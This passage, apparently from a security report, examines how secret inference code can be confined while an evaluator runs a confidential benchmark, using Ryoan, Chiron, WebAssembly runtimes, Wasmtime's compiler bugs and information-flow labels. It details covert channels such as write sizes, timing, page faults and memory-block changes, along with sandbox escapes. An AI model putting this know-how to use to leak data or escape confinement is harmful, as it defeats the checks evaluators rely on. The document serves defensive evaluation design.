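Before sending anything, the user approves a specification that lists the modules and the connections between them. A master enclave starts a copy of Ryoan in a separate enclave for each module, checks the copies and forwards their attestations to the user. The hashes in these attestations cover Ryoan, not the module, so the user can compare them with a public value. Ryoan then checks the module's signature. The prototype accepts any module the company has signed, which would let an owner change its inference code between runs. Ryoan could instead identify modules by their hash, and an evaluation should use that option.

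Once the verifier has approved the module's code, the module initializes. Ryoan doesn't confine it yet, because it has received no secrets except its own company's, so it can read files and use the network. ClamAV, for example, takes about 25 seconds to load its virus database. A language model's server could load the model's weights at this stage. When the module is ready, it requests work from Ryoan, and Ryoan copies the module's writable memory as a checkpoint.

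The email arrives through an encrypted channel that ends inside the enclave. Ryoan reads the whole message before giving any of it to the module. From then on, the module can't call the operating system. It can still create temporary files, for example to unpack a PDF attachment, but Ryoan keeps them in the enclave's memory. Scanning one email takes about an eighth of a second. When the module signals that it has finished, Ryoan adjusts the result to a preset size, encrypts it and sends it to the next module, which combines it with a spam filter's result and returns both to the user.

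Ryoan then restores the module's memory to the checkpoint, erasing everything the module derived from the email. The restore takes less than 10 milliseconds, and ClamAV doesn't have to reload its database for every message.

### What each rule prevents

The ban on calls to the operating system also stops indirect leaks. If Ryoan let a module write to disk and encrypted everything it wrote, the module could still send a signal through the sizes of its writes. In the slides for their talk, Hunt and colleagues let 8 bytes stand for 0 and 16 bytes for 1, so seven writes spell out 0101110. File reads can carry the same kind of signal, because the operating system can observe how often the module requests data and how much it requests.

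Ryoan therefore supplies files from memory and allocates working memory from a pool whose size it fixes before the data arrives. The whole module must stay in memory until it finishes, because moving parts of it to disk would show the operating system which parts it was using. Hunt and colleagues considered oblivious RAM, a technique that hides which data a program is reading, but judged it too slow.

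The size of the output could also carry a message, so Ryoan makes the output size a fixed function of the input size, and the user can see that function in the specification. For an input of $n$ bytes, a translation might always have $2n$ bytes, and a virus scanner might return the $n$ bytes it received plus one bit for its verdict. Ryoan pads outputs that are too short and cuts off those that are too long, so the host sees the same size whatever the email says. If a translation loses its last sentence, Hunt and colleagues consider that the developer's mistake for not allowing for the longest possible result.

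Ryoan resets a module after each input, which enforces Lampson's rule that a confined program must keep no memory between calls. Once a module has received an input, it also can't save anything to permanent storage, because it could read the file after the reset. The host might try to make a module process the same input twice by replaying the encrypted message, so Ryoan sets up all its connections again whenever one breaks. Data also can't flow in a circle between modules.

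Some services need modules from several companies that don't trust one another. In an example based on the genetics company 23andMe, the company's first module turns a customer's genome and medical history into a list of health features. A module from Amazon predicts diseases from the list, and a second 23andMe module reports the result. The choice of features is 23andMe's trade secret. Ryoan labels data with a tag for each party whose secrets it may contain, and a module can remove only its own company's tag. Amazon's module can't remove 23andMe's tag from the features, so it can't pass them to the customer. Ryoan removes the customer's tag only when it delivers the result to the customer. An evaluator with a secret grading program could use the same arrangement to run it next to the owner's secret model.

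### Timing and hardware channels

A module can still leak information through when it finishes, because the host can see when Ryoan sends the output. Hunt and colleagues don't claim to prevent this leak, but a module can use it only once per request. If Ryoan released outputs at only eight possible times, each request would reveal at most three bits, because $\log_2 8 = 3$. A single fixed time would reveal nothing, but every request would then take as long as the slowest. Hunt and colleagues left a version of Ryoan with fixed times to future work.

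Repeated inputs weaken the limit. A module with access to random numbers can pick one bit of its input at random and reveal it through its finishing time. If the user sends the same input often enough, the module eventually reveals all of it. Ryoan lets users deny a module random numbers, but this would be awkward in an evaluation, because a language model's words are usually sampled at random and evaluators often repeat a question to see how much the answers vary.

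The hardware provides more ways out. Hunt and colleagues exclude four of them and acknowledge that each one compromises Ryoan's goals:

- **Page faults.** The operating system manages an enclave's memory in pages of 4 kilobytes and can record which pages the enclave uses. Other researchers had already reconstructed words and images from such records.
- **Cache timing.** Programs that share a processor core can detect each other's use of its fast memory by timing their own.
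- **The memory bus.** SGX encrypts the contents of memory but not the addresses, so someone with a probe on the wiring can see which locations the processor uses.
- **Performance counters.** Processors count events such as cache misses, and some of these counters keep running while an enclave works.

Security researchers usually worry that an honest program may leak hints through these channels by accident, but a hostile program can do much worse by using them deliberately. It could touch one page of memory to send a 0 and another to send a 1, and keep doing this throughout the request while the host records the message. The limit of one signal per request doesn't apply here. Ryoan's way of restoring the checkpoint also adds some page faults, which its designers accepted because the channel was already open.

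On the hardware of 2016, Ryoan would not have stopped a determined owner who was also the host. It would have blocked the easy ways to leak data, including the network connection that the Gemini libraries might have opened, but not those that require the owner to plan an attack and modify the operating system. Hunt and colleagues built the prototype partly to show chip makers why these leaks matter, and proposed that enclaves handle their own page faults. An independent host would also help a good deal, because the owner's module would have nobody on the machine to signal to unless the owner bribed one of the host's employees or rented a virtual machine on the same computer.

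### Measured and simulated costs

Ryoan needs instructions from the second version of SGX, which nobody could buy in 2016, so Hunt and colleagues used a laptop with the first version. They measured the slowdown from the sandbox, the encryption and the checkpoints by running them on the laptop's processor, and estimated the slowdown from the enclave by adding delays. Entering and leaving an enclave took 3.9 microseconds on the real hardware. They assumed the new instructions would take a tenth of that because they expected them to be simpler. They also wrote a software emulator with the new instructions to test that the system worked.

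| Workload | Input | Slowdown compared with ordinary Linux | Further increase if the new instructions took 3.9 microseconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email filtering | 250 emails, 30% with attachments | 48% | 25% |
| Health analysis | 20,000 records of 1.4 kilobytes | 419% | 14% |
| Image processing | 12 images | 27% | 7% |
| Translation | 30 short paragraphs | 91% | 4% |

Health analysis took more than five times as long with Ryoan because each record needs only about a millisecond of analysis, and buffering, padding and restoring the checkpoint take longer than that. An image takes about two seconds to process, to which the sandbox and encryption added 18% and the checkpoints only 3%. Translation, the closest of the four workloads to a language model, took almost twice as long with Ryoan. A language model could therefore slow down considerably too, even though it takes seconds to answer, which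 suggests that the fixed overhead would hardly matter.

### Chiron, for secret training code

Two years later, some of the same researchers applied Ryoan to machine learning in *Chiron* (Hunt, Song and colleagues, 2018). Services such as Google's Prediction API trained models on customers' data without revealing the training method or the model. Chiron lets the provider of such a service keep its method secret while hiding the customers' data from it.

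The provider's code runs in a Ryoan sandbox, where it examines the data, chooses a type of model and writes a description of the model. It passes the description to Theano, a public machine-learning library that runs in the same enclave but outside the sandbox. Theano translates the description into machine code and carries out each training step, while the provider's code supplies batches of data and decides when to stop. The final model is stored encrypted under a key that only the customer knows.

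Theano is outside the sandbox because it generates machine code as it runs, which Ryoan doesn't allow a module to do. The designers could have put Theano inside and had the verifier check the new code each time. Users would then have had less software to trust, but training would have been slower. The designers cite an overhead of up to 43% for Native Client on one set of standard tests. Even with Theano outside the sandbox, they had to replace its usual compiler, `gcc`, because `gcc` always writes files that the host could observe.

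Like the allow-list for Gemini, Chiron lets a company hide a sequence of public operations. It is safer against tricks with names in the provider's code, because the sandbox restricts the underlying machine code. However, Theano has to be correct even when hostile code writes the model description. Secret operations are as much of a problem as they were with Gemini, since Theano does the heavy computing and has to be public.

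Chiron's main addition to Ryoan is support for training across several enclaves, which large jobs need. Each enclave trains a copy of the model on part of the data. At intervals it sends its changes to a parameter server in another enclave, which combines the changes from all the copies and returns the updated parameters. The host can't read these messages but can observe their timing. If each enclave sent one after every training step, the provider's code could signal to the host by making some steps longer.

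Chiron therefore runs the exchange in a separate thread, which repeatedly sleeps for a set time and then sends a fixed-size message, whatever the training code is doing. This is Lampson's masking, applied to traffic between machines. The thread takes its timing from the host, but the host has no access to the data and so can't make the timing depend on it.

Exchanging parameters at fixed intervals lowers accuracy somewhat, because an enclave may spend a whole step improving parameters that the others have already changed. Hunt and colleagues measured the effect on CIFAR, a set of 50,000 small training images, with a model of 2.3 million parameters. When eight enclaves on one machine exchanged parameters before and after each step, the model classified 88.28% of the test images correctly. With a fixed interval equal to the average length of a step, accuracy fell to 81.09%. Exchanging three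 times in that interval raised it to 86.66%.

With exchanges tied to the training steps, Chiron took 4 to 20% longer than plain Theano to train on CIFAR. In a larger test, 16 enclaves trained a model of 6 million parameters on 250,000 photographs, and Chiron added 16% to the training time. The model's top prediction was right for 52.41% of the test images, compared with 55.12% without Chiron. The training times again include estimated delays for the second version of SGX.

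The enclaves also have to agree on one model, because each sees different data. Chiron lets each enclave broadcast one fixed-size message to do this, and the timing of the message can leak a few bits. A customer who won't accept this leak can send every enclave the same random sample of data, so that each can reach the same decision alone. SGX doesn't stop a host from starting extra copies of an enclave and redirecting traffic to them, so the customer also checks that all the training enclaves report the same random number from the same parameter server. An evaluation spread over many machines would need a similar check.

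After training, the customer sends encrypted queries to a separate enclave that holds the model. The provider's secret code may need to prepare each image, so it runs there in another Ryoan sandbox, and Chiron adjusts every reply to a fixed size. This query stage is the part of Chiron most like an evaluation, and running it this way added less than 1% to the time for 100,000 images.

A hostile provider could still encode data in the number of training rounds, the total training time or a refusal to finish. Hunt and colleagues estimate that these channels could leak dozens of bits. Chiron also has the same hardware channels as Ryoan. Some learning algorithms avoid the page-fault channel because their memory access patterns don't depend on the data, but a customer can't check whether a secret algorithm has this property.

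### Adapting the rules to a language model

Ryoan's rule for output size needs only a small change. The length of a question is a poor guide to the length of a good answer, since a one-line mathematics problem may need pages of proof. The evaluator could instead set one maximum and have the sandbox pad every answer to it. A thousand answers padded to 100 kilobytes each would total only 100 megabytes. Hiding the response time is more burdensome, because the sandbox would have to hold a one-word answer until the longest permitted answer could have finished. The server also couldn't send each word as soon as the model produced it, as chat services do, because the pace would be visible.

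The rule of one input between resets is harder to keep because model servers process many prompts in a batch. A GPU working on one prompt at a time wastes most of its capacity. Hunt and colleagues allow a user to send several inputs between resets, but warn that an email filter could then take a password from one message and leak it slowly while processing the others.

An evaluator could avoid this by treating the whole benchmark as one input and all the answers as one output. The server could then batch the questions as it liked, and the host would see only one finishing time. The inference code could encode any part of the benchmark in that time, but only once. This approach won't work if the evaluator writes new questions in response to earlier answers, unless the program that writes them also runs inside the enclave.

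A language model can use a key-value cache under these rules. The cache stores intermediate results for the text so far, so that the model needn't recompute them for every new word. Within one request it is ordinary working memory, which the sandbox can erase afterwards. If every question begins with the same public instructions, the server can process those before any question arrives and keep the result in the checkpoint. Ryoan restores only the pages that a module has modified, so it wouldn't need to restore the weights, which don't change during a test.

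Chiron's fixed-rate exchange doesn't transfer so easily to inference across several GPUs. Training tolerates slightly outdated parameters, but a model that spans several GPUs can't produce correct answers from outdated intermediate results, so each GPU has to wait for the others. The sandbox's designers would need to schedule this traffic in advance, allowing enough time for the slowest step.

The software and hardware have bigger problems. Native Client gives each module 4 gigabytes of memory, while a model with 7 billion parameters needs 14 gigabytes if each parameter takes two bytes. Chiron couldn't use GPUs because none of them had enclaves in 2018. NVIDIA's H100 now has one, but Native Client's verifier can check only code for ordinary processors, not GPU kernels. A confined module also couldn't start a GPU kernel, because it would have to call the operating system. Google has announced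 that it is deprecating Native Client on every platform except ChromeOS, and WebAssembly, a newer format for sandboxed code, has taken over most of its role.

In August 2018, a few months after the Chiron paper, researchers published Foreshadow, an attack on SGX that read the contents of enclaves and extracted a machine's attestation key. Intel issued fixes, but in 2025 another team extracted such a key with WireTap, a device made from cheap parts that they attached to a server's memory. The host has the physical access needed to do the same. With a stolen key, the host could forge an attestation for Ryoan, receive the evaluator's questions and run the owner's code without a sandbox.

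## WebAssembly in ad auctions and the Wasmtime compiler bug

WebAssembly is a set of instructions for an imaginary processor, unlike Native Client, which checks machine code for a real one. This processor has no way to open a file, contact a network or read another program's memory. A compiler translates C++ or Rust into these instructions and packs them into a file called a module. A program called a runtime then translates the module into machine code on the computer that will run it. *MSWasm* (2022) describes WebAssembly programs as running in an isolated sandbox "by construction".

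WebAssembly suits secret programs because the runtime can be public while the module stays private. Google used this approach in servers that ran advertising companies' secret code on data about web users. However, the sandbox depends on the runtime translating the module correctly, and in 2023 the developers of Wasmtime, a popular runtime, disclosed a serious bug in its compiler.

### How WebAssembly confines a module

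Before running a module, the runtime checks all its instructions. Each instruction accepts and produces fixed types of value. For example, `i32.add` needs two 32-bit integers, and the runtime rejects a module that might give it anything else. *Memory Safety Preservation for WebAssembly* (2019) notes that WebAssembly is type-safe and that its formal definition rules out undefined behaviour. In C, by contrast, a program that writes past the end of an array may do almost anything, depending on the compiler.

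A module can't jump to an address it has calculated. Its branches can lead only to the start or end of a surrounding block of code, and its calls refer to functions by number. If it has to choose a function while running, it picks one from a table, and the runtime checks that the entry exists and has the expected type. The runtime keeps return addresses outside the module's memory, so the module can't overwrite them.

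That memory is a single array of bytes, numbered from 0. Suppose it has $n$ bytes, and an instruction reads $k$ bytes at position $a$ plus a constant $c$. The read succeeds only if

$$a + c + k \le n.$$

Otherwise the runtime stops the program, which is called a trap. *Cage* (2024) classifies this protection as software fault isolation, the technique that Ryoan used. The protection doesn't repair bugs inside the module. *AndroWasm* (2026) cites work by Lehmann and colleagues, who found that memory errors in C programs often remain exploitable after translation to WebAssembly. But an attacker who exploits such an error gains control only of the module, which the evaluator already assumes is hostile.

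So far the module can only calculate and rearrange its own memory. To do anything else, it has to import a function from the runtime. Here is a complete toy module for an evaluation:

```wat
(module
  (import "eval" "read_question"
    (func $read (param i32 i32) (result i32)))
  (import "eval" "write_answer"
    (func $write (param i32 i32)))
  (memory 1)
  (func (export "run") (local $n i32)
    (local.set $n (call $read (i32.const 0) (i32.const 4096)))
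    (call $write (i32.const 0) (local.get $n))))
```

The call to `$read` copies a question of up to 4,096 bytes into the module's memory at position 0 and returns the question's length. The call to `$write` sends the same bytes back as the answer. An owner's real module might have millions of instructions between the two calls, but the evaluator would need to read only the list of imports, which standard tools can extract from the compiled file.

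If the owner added an import that opens a network connection, the module would fail to start, because the evaluator's runtime doesn't provide that function. This restriction is stronger than the allow-list in the Gemini pilot, because hidden Python code can make a permitted name refer to a forbidden function. A WebAssembly runtime connects each import to its function before the module starts, and no instruction looks up functions by name.

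The imported functions must be correct too. `write_answer` receives a position and a length from hostile code. If it didn't check that both stay within the module's memory, it might copy out bytes from outside that memory, such as the next question. The module can also delay an answer or store earlier questions. An evaluator can prevent stored questions from carrying over by starting a fresh copy of the module for each question, much as Ryoan restores a checkpoint.

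### Secret advertising code on private data

Google's Privacy Sandbox was a programme to replace the cookies that advertisers use to follow people across websites. In one part, called Protected Audience, the browser might record that its user had looked at running shoes. Advertisers could then bid to show that user an advertisement without learning their identity. Bidding needs current information, such as how much of an advertiser's budget is left, so advertising companies could run database servers inside enclaves. They could add their own functions to process the browser's requests, and wanted to keep those functions secret.

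Zhan explains in *Key/Value service user-defined functions (UDFs)* that only the company running the server knew the function's code. The company was therefore in the position of a model's owner, and the user was in the position of the evaluator. Attestation covered the published server software but not the function, and the design relied on the surrounding software to protect users' privacy.

At start-up, the server loaded the company's function and data from cloud storage. When a browser sent a request, the server divided the requested items into groups and called the function once for each group. The function could look up entries in the server's database through a read-only call, `getValues`, and it returned its result as structured text. The server then combined the results and replied to the browser.

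A Google library called Roma ran the functions. Its central requirement, according to Agarwal, Meric and colleagues in *Roma Bring-Your-Own-Binary*, is that a function must process requests without any discernible side effects. Roma used V8, the engine that runs JavaScript and WebAssembly in Chrome, and ran it inside a second sandbox, Sandbox2, which restricts what a Linux process can do. A function that broke out of V8 would still be inside Sandbox2. Companies could write their functions in JavaScript or WebAssembly, although at first WebAssembly code could run only when JavaScript called it.

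Google later let companies supply ordinary compiled programs as well. Roma ran each program inside gVisor, a sandbox for Linux programs, as a separate process with its own view of the file system, and cleaned up after it finished. Like a Ryoan module, the program could do its preparation before it read the request. Agarwal and colleagues wanted to spare companies from rewriting their code, and reported, without giving figures, that heavy computations ran faster in C++ and Go than in WebAssembly or JavaScript. Companies evidently found WebAssembly inconvenient even for functions far smaller than a language model.

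### What the functions could still send out

The function's main output was its reply to the user's browser. Zhan's general interface allowed the reply to contain any value the structured text format could represent, and the ad-auction version still allowed free text. This was fairly safe as long as only the browser received the reply.

The function could also write log messages for debugging, within the server's limits. Google's *KV Services* (2025) prohibits logs of individual events but allows monitoring for security and abuse. For Protected App Signals, a related system for phone apps, Google's *Protected App Signals developer's guide* (2024) records that the functions that made bids and reported wins were given "egress support", a permitted way to send data out. Advertising companies needed some feedback to improve their bidding, and a model owner would probably ask for something similar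 to find out why its server was slow or had crashed.

Zhan also warns that the first version of the software did not yet enforce the published design's privacy rules on functions.

Google told the web standards body W3C that the auction servers would expose no more to others than an auction inside the browser would, according to W3C TAG's *Review for Protected Audiences Bidding and Auction Services API*. Mozilla judged that Protected Audience as a whole fell well short of its own privacy goals and that some of its problems had no known solution.

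The worst leak went through the hardware. In *SNPeek*, Zhang, Cheu and colleagues (2025), a team mostly from Google, considered a malicious advertising company that ran the server on its own machines. Attestation would correctly report that the enclave was running Google's software with a sandbox around the company's function, but the company would control both the function and the hypervisor, the software that manages the computer's virtual machines. A model owner that hosts its own evaluation has the same control.

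The team used a confidential virtual machine on an AMD processor. AMD's encryption always turns the same contents at the same address into the same encrypted bytes, so the hypervisor can't read the memory but can detect which parts have changed. Memory is encrypted in 16-byte blocks, so 4 kilobytes holds 256 blocks, one for each possible value of a byte. The function can send a byte by changing the block with that number, and the hypervisor recovers the byte by checking which block changed.

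Zhang and colleagues sent 48 bytes of a user's data 100 times from WebAssembly code inside V8. The data arrived without errors, at an average of 497 kilobits per second. At that speed, a benchmark of 1,000 questions of 1,000 characters each would take about 16 seconds to copy. The sandbox worked as designed, because a WebAssembly module may write to its own memory.

Intel's and Arm's confidential virtual machines prevent the hypervisor from reading encrypted memory, and AMD plans to do so on newer processors. Blocking these reads closes the channel that Zhang and colleagues measured. But they also confirmed that a function can signal through its choice of memory pages, and they report that page and cache channels remain open on AMD, Intel and Arm. All three manufacturers treat such leaks as the software developer's responsibility.

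Noise can hide some leaks from honest programs. Zhang and colleagues also studied public Google software that counts common words or web addresses from many people's devices. A host watching memory accesses could tell whether one person had contributed a new address, because the program did one more round of work. Adding a random number of dummy entries, about 200 on average with strict settings, largely hid the difference in that stage, but memory accesses in an earlier stage still revealed it.

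In *Hardening Confidential Federated Compute against Side-channel Attacks*, Bell-Clark, Cheu and colleagues (2026) use similar noise against two side channels in Google's platform for such statistics. The method relies on differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's data can change what an attacker observes. It works when the developers know which quantity leaks and can add noise to it. Secret inference code could signal through a different quantity and repeat the signal until the noise averaged out.

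Google ended the advertising programme for commercial reasons. Its decision to keep third-party cookies in Chrome left advertisers with little reason to adopt a replacement. In October 2025, *Update on Plans for Privacy Sandbox Technologies* (Chavez, 2025) announced that Google would retire Protected Audience and several other parts of the programme because few companies used them. A month later, *Intent to Deprecate and Remove* (Jensen, 2025) reported that almost no auctions still had a winner. Google planned to switch off the servers by the end of the year and remove the browser feature in Chrome 150. In February 2026, it archived the repository that contains Zhan's document. The design is still useful to study, but it never had a long period of heavy use in which attackers might have tested it.

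### The missing truncation in Wasmtime

Wasmtime is an open-source runtime from the Bytecode Alliance, a group of companies and universities. Its main compiler, Cranelift, translates WebAssembly into machine code. OSV's *GHSA-ff4p-7xrq-q5r8* (2023) describes CVE-2023-26489, an error in Cranelift, and rates its severity at 9.9 out of 10. The error did not affect Roma, which used V8.

Wasmtime usually avoids checking every memory access separately, because that would slow programs down. A position in a WebAssembly memory normally has 32 bits, so it can't exceed 4 gigabytes. By default, Wasmtime protects up to 6 gigabytes of addresses from the start of the memory. The processor stops any access to addresses in that range that don't belong to the module. This makes the explicit check unnecessary, provided that the compiled code never reaches beyond the protected range.

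Programs often multiply a position by 8, because many kinds of data take up eight bytes. In 32-bit arithmetic, WebAssembly keeps only the lowest 32 bits of the result. Intel and AMD processors can do this multiplication as part of a memory access, and Cranelift used that feature to save an instruction. The processor, however, calculates the address with 64 bits and keeps the extra ones. If the memory starts at $b$ and the module supplies $x$, the correct address and the one Cranelift produced were

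$$b + (8x \bmod 2^{32}) \quad\text{and}\quad b + 8x.$$

For $x = 1{,}000{,}000{,}000$, the correct address is about 3.7 gigabytes past $b$, but the compiled code accessed memory 8 gigabytes past $b$, beyond the protected range. A module could therefore reach about 34 gigabytes from the start of its memory. Native Client's verifier rejects code that leaves out this truncation, but Wasmtime ran Cranelift's output without such a verifier.

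The error removed the guarantee that a module can read and write only its own memory. A module that exploited it would still have followed WebAssembly's rules, so it would have passed every check of its types and imports. Depending on the layout, it might have reached the memory of another module or of the program running Wasmtime. In an evaluation, that program might hold later questions or encryption keys. A hostile module might also have been able to change the program's data to make it do things that no import allowed.

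Attestation would not have helped, because the hash would have correctly identified a faulty version of Wasmtime. The evaluator might not have noticed a forbidden access afterwards, because according to OSV it either succeeded silently or looked like an ordinary trap.

Wasmtime's developers removed the faulty translation rules in versions 4.0.1, 5.0.1 and 6.0.1. Users who couldn't update could turn on explicit checks, which might slow programs considerably, or reserve a much larger range of unusable addresses.

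### Twelve advisories in one day

On 9 April 2026, Wasmtime's developers published 12 security advisories, three times as many as in all of 2025. Bytecode Alliance's *Wasmtime's April 9, 2026 Security Advisories* (2026) reports that the team had found 11 of them in three weeks with tools based on large language models. Two were critical, as many as in the project's whole earlier history. Some of the 2026 faults matter more than others to an evaluator:

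| Fault | Part of Wasmtime | Effect | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-34971 | Cranelift | A module can escape its sandbox | Arm processors, 64-bit memories and Spectre defences switched off |
| CVE-2026-34987 | Winch, a newer compiler | A module can access memory before or after its own | Only if the user selects Winch; shown to work on Arm |
| CVE-2026-34941 | Text conversion | Wasmtime reads outside the intended memory | Programs that pass certain kinds of text between components |
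| CVE-2026-34988 | Pooling allocator, which reuses memory | Data leaks from one running module to another | Programs that use this allocator |

GCVE's *GHSA-jhxm-h53p-jm7w* (2026) notes that the critical Cranelift fault affected nobody who kept the default Spectre defences on. Docker Scout's *CVE-2026-34987* explains that Winch isn't the default compiler, and that its fault may not be reachable in practice on Intel and AMD processors. Neither critical fault affected Cranelift on those processors, the combination most production systems use. An evaluator can therefore reduce its risk by choosing common settings and leaving newer features off.

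The leak between running modules has a severity score of only 2.3 out of 10, but it matters for an evaluation that starts a fresh module for each question, because a fresh start erases the previous question only if the runtime clears the memory. The three faults in passing text show that moving data across the sandbox's boundary needs as much care as the sandbox itself. Wasmtime had automatic random-input tests for valid text but none for invalid text, which is what a hostile module would send.

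The team found few new faults after the first week and none after the second. This is encouraging but doesn't prove that none remain, since the same tools will improve. An AI company with a strong unreleased model could run its own search and might find a fault in the evaluator's runtime before the runtime's developers do.

### Checking and proving the translation

One defence is to check the machine code after compilation, as Native Client does. Johnson, Thien and colleagues built such a checker, VeriWasm, in 2021 for Lucet, an earlier WebAssembly compiler. It confirms that every memory access and jump stays inside the sandbox. A checker of this kind should have rejected the faulty code of 2023, because 8 times a 32-bit number can exceed 32 bits. The check finishes before the program starts, so it doesn't slow the program down.

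Another approach is to prove that the compiler can't produce unsafe code. Bosamiya, Lim and Parno (2022) built two such compilers. For vWasm, they wrote a machine-checked proof that its output stays in the sandbox whatever module it receives. rWasm translates the module into the safe part of the programming language Rust, whose rules prevent access to other memory. According to *AndroWasm*, the resulting programs run at speeds close to those of conventional, unproved methods. With rWasm, though, the evaluator also has to trust the Rust compiler.

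A proof also has to be updated when the software changes. Wasmtime's developers had formally verified the rules Cranelift uses to choose machine instructions, but one of the critical bugs of 2026 was in those rules. A change in version 32 had introduced it, and nobody had updated the mathematical model to match. When the team updated the mathematical model, the verification found the same bug that the language model had found. The Bytecode Alliance now plans to run the verification automatically whenever the rules change.

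An evaluator could also return to native machine code. Lightweight Fault Isolation, which Yedidia published in 2024, updates Native Client's approach for Arm processors. Yedidia measured an average slowdown of about 7%. Sandboxed programs can still use many of the processor's own instructions, including those for vector arithmetic, which makes the method more attractive than WebAssembly for inference code. But each sandbox has only 4 gigabytes of memory, the same limit that ruled out large models in Native Client.

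### When the processor reads ahead

Even correctly compiled code can leak data through speculative execution. To save time, a processor guesses which way a program will branch and starts on the next instructions before it knows whether it guessed right. If the program checks that a position is inside its memory, the processor may read from a forbidden position before the check finishes. It then discards the result, but the read may leave traces in the cache, the processor's fast memory. Spectre attacks recover data from these traces.

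*Hardware-Software Contracts for Secure Speculation* (Guarnieri, Köpf and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes *sandboxing*, which prevents a possibly malicious program from reading outside its own region, from *constant-time programming*, which prevents an honest program from revealing secrets it is allowed to read. The team analysed several proposed processor designs that restrict speculation and proved that ordinary bounds checks were enough for sandboxing on them, but constant-time programs needed further measures to be safe on the same designs.

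An evaluator needs sandboxing to keep the inference code away from encryption keys and future questions. But the code is supposed to read the current question, so even a perfect defence against speculative reads would not stop it from signalling that question to the host. The channel that Zhang and colleagues measured doesn't use speculation.

Software can provide similar protection on existing processors, but it slows programs down. Narayan, Disselkoen and colleagues built a WebAssembly compiler called Swivel (2021) to resist Spectre attacks. The versions that use randomisation to make attacks harder slowed standard test programs by at most 10.3%. The versions that rule the attacks out slowed the same programs by 3.3% to 240.2%, depending on the program and the available processor features. Wasmtime also includes some Spectre defences by default.

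### Running a language model in WebAssembly

Memory limits are an immediate obstacle for a language model, as they were with Native Client. Zhang and colleagues report that V8 limited memory to 4 gigabytes in Google's advertising servers. Newer versions of WebAssembly allow 64-bit positions, which make much larger memories possible. But Wasmtime can't surround a memory with enough unusable addresses to catch every 64-bit position, so it has to check accesses explicitly. *Cage* speeds up these checks with a feature of some Arm processors that attaches tags to memory.

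The owner would also have to recompile its software to WebAssembly. This often works well for C++ code if the owner has the source for every library the code uses. Python itself runs in WebAssembly, but each compiled extension must be compiled for it separately, and libraries such as PyTorch contain much code written for particular processors. A serving program also needs threads, files and network connections. The evaluator could supply harmless substitutes for some of these, such as an in-memory file system, but each one adds another import to review.

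WebAssembly threads can share memory, so a module can make an accurate clock by having one thread count continuously while another works, even if the evaluator hasn't supplied a clock. Spectre attacks need such a clock to tell whether data is in the cache. Forbidding shared memory removes this clock but also restricts the model to one processor core, unless the evaluator runs several modules that exchange data through imported functions.

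Inference on an ordinary processor depends on vector instructions, which perform the same operation on several numbers at once. WebAssembly's vectors hold 128 bits, or four 32-bit numbers. Many server processors have 512-bit vectors that hold sixteen, and some have matrix-multiplication instructions that WebAssembly can't use. In *Not So Fast* (2019), Jangda, Powers and colleagues found that WebAssembly ran a standard set of test programs on average 45% slower than native code in Firefox and 55% slower in Chrome. Compilers have improved since then, but language models rely much more on wide vectors than those programs did, so their slowdown could well be larger.

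A large model needs GPUs, but WebAssembly has no GPU instructions, so the module would have to import functions that start GPU kernels. These functions could belong to a general interface such as WebGPU or to one written for the evaluation. The WebAssembly runtime would check the code running on the CPU but not what the GPU kernels did.

Edgeless Systems, which sells confidential computing software, chose to sandbox existing servers instead. According to its documentation, vLLM and NVIDIA Triton, two widely used programs for serving models, change too often for regular review. The company runs such software in gVisor inside a confidential environment to prevent it from leaking user data to unprotected memory, the disk or the network. Google made the same choice when it let advertising companies bring compiled programs.

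WebAssembly may still be useful for a smaller part of the work. The owner could put its secret sequence of operations in a module and import public functions for the heavy arithmetic, such as `matmul` for multiplying matrices. The module would pass these functions a number identifying each matrix, while the matrices stayed outside the module in GPU memory. Chiron similarly divided the work between secret training code and the public library Theano.

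The imports would then serve as the allow-list, without the Gemini pilot's problem of renamed functions. The small module would fit easily into 4 gigabytes and lose little time to slower arithmetic. The public functions would have to check every request from the module, including the sizes of the matrices. The owner would still have to replace any secret GPU kernels with public ones.

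## Labels that follow data in HiStar and Project Oak

A WebAssembly runtime controls which functions one secret module can call, but an evaluation usually involves several programs, such as a server that produces the answers, a grading program that reads them, and another program that collects error messages. If the evaluator confines only the server, it has to check separately that the other programs don't pass the questions on. With information-flow control, the evaluator attaches a label to the questions, and anything derived from them must carry the same label. The evaluator then only has to check the programs that may remove the label and the system that enforces the labels.

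### Denning's lattice

Denning (1976), in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*, worked out the rules that such labels have to obey. One of her examples is a computer that holds medical, financial and criminal records. A label there is any set made up of *med*, *fin* and *crim*, which gives eight possible labels, including the empty one. Data may flow from a place $A$ to a place $B$ only if $B$'s label includes everything in $A$'s label, and a result computed from two pieces of data carries the labels of both:

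$$L_A \subseteq L_B, \qquad L_{f(a,b)} = L_a \cup L_b.$$

Medical data may therefore go into a file with the label {med, fin}, but not into one with the label {fin}.

The eight labels form a lattice, an ordered set in which any two members have a lowest member above both and a highest member below both. For {med} and {fin}, these are {med, fin} and the empty label. Denning argued that any consistent set of labels has this structure, including military ranks from unclassified to top secret. If data may go from $a$ to $b$ and from $b$ to $c$, the rules must let it go from $a$ to $c$, because a program could move it in two steps. Rules that allow `c = a + b` must also allow `c = a`, because a program could set `b` to zero.

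Running programs have labels too. A program may read a file only if the program's label includes the file's label, and may write to a file only if the file's label includes the program's. To read medical records, a program must first add *med* to its label, which programmers call becoming tainted. From then on, it can write only to places labeled *med*, even if what it writes is harmless. Any program that reads its output becomes tainted too.

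Under these rules alone, no secret could ever leave the computer. Practical systems therefore need declassifiers, which have the right to remove a label.

### Branches, errors and endless loops

A program can reveal a secret without copying it. Suppose `a` is a secret bit that is true if a question mentions anthrax, and consider this program, adapted from an example that Denning credits to Fenton:

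```python
b = False
c = False
if not a: c = True
if not c: b = True
```

A simple tracker might label a variable only when the program runs an assignment that depends on a secret. Suppose `a` is secret, `b` and `c` start as false, and the program sets `c` to true if `a` is false, then sets `b` to true if `c` is false. If `a` is true, `c` stays false and unlabeled, so `b` becomes true and also gets no label, because its assignment depended only on `c`. If `a` is false, `c` becomes true and gets a label, but the program skips the assignment to `b`, which stays false and unlabeled. In both cases `b` ends up equal to `a`, and the tracker treats it as public.

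Denning calls this an implicit flow. In her remedy, a compiler finds every variable that a branch might have changed and inserts instructions that update the variable's label whether or not the branch runs. The compiler needs the program's source code. A cruder method, which works even on a program that nobody has inspected, is to label the whole program instead of its variables. Once the program has read `a`, everything it writes must go to a place with `a`'s label, whichever branches it takes.

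Refused operations can also leak data. Denning points out that a program could send its owner a secret number by attempting that many forbidden operations, if the owner can see a log of the failures. An evaluator's sandbox should therefore hide its list of blocked calls from the owner, even if the list would help the owner debug.

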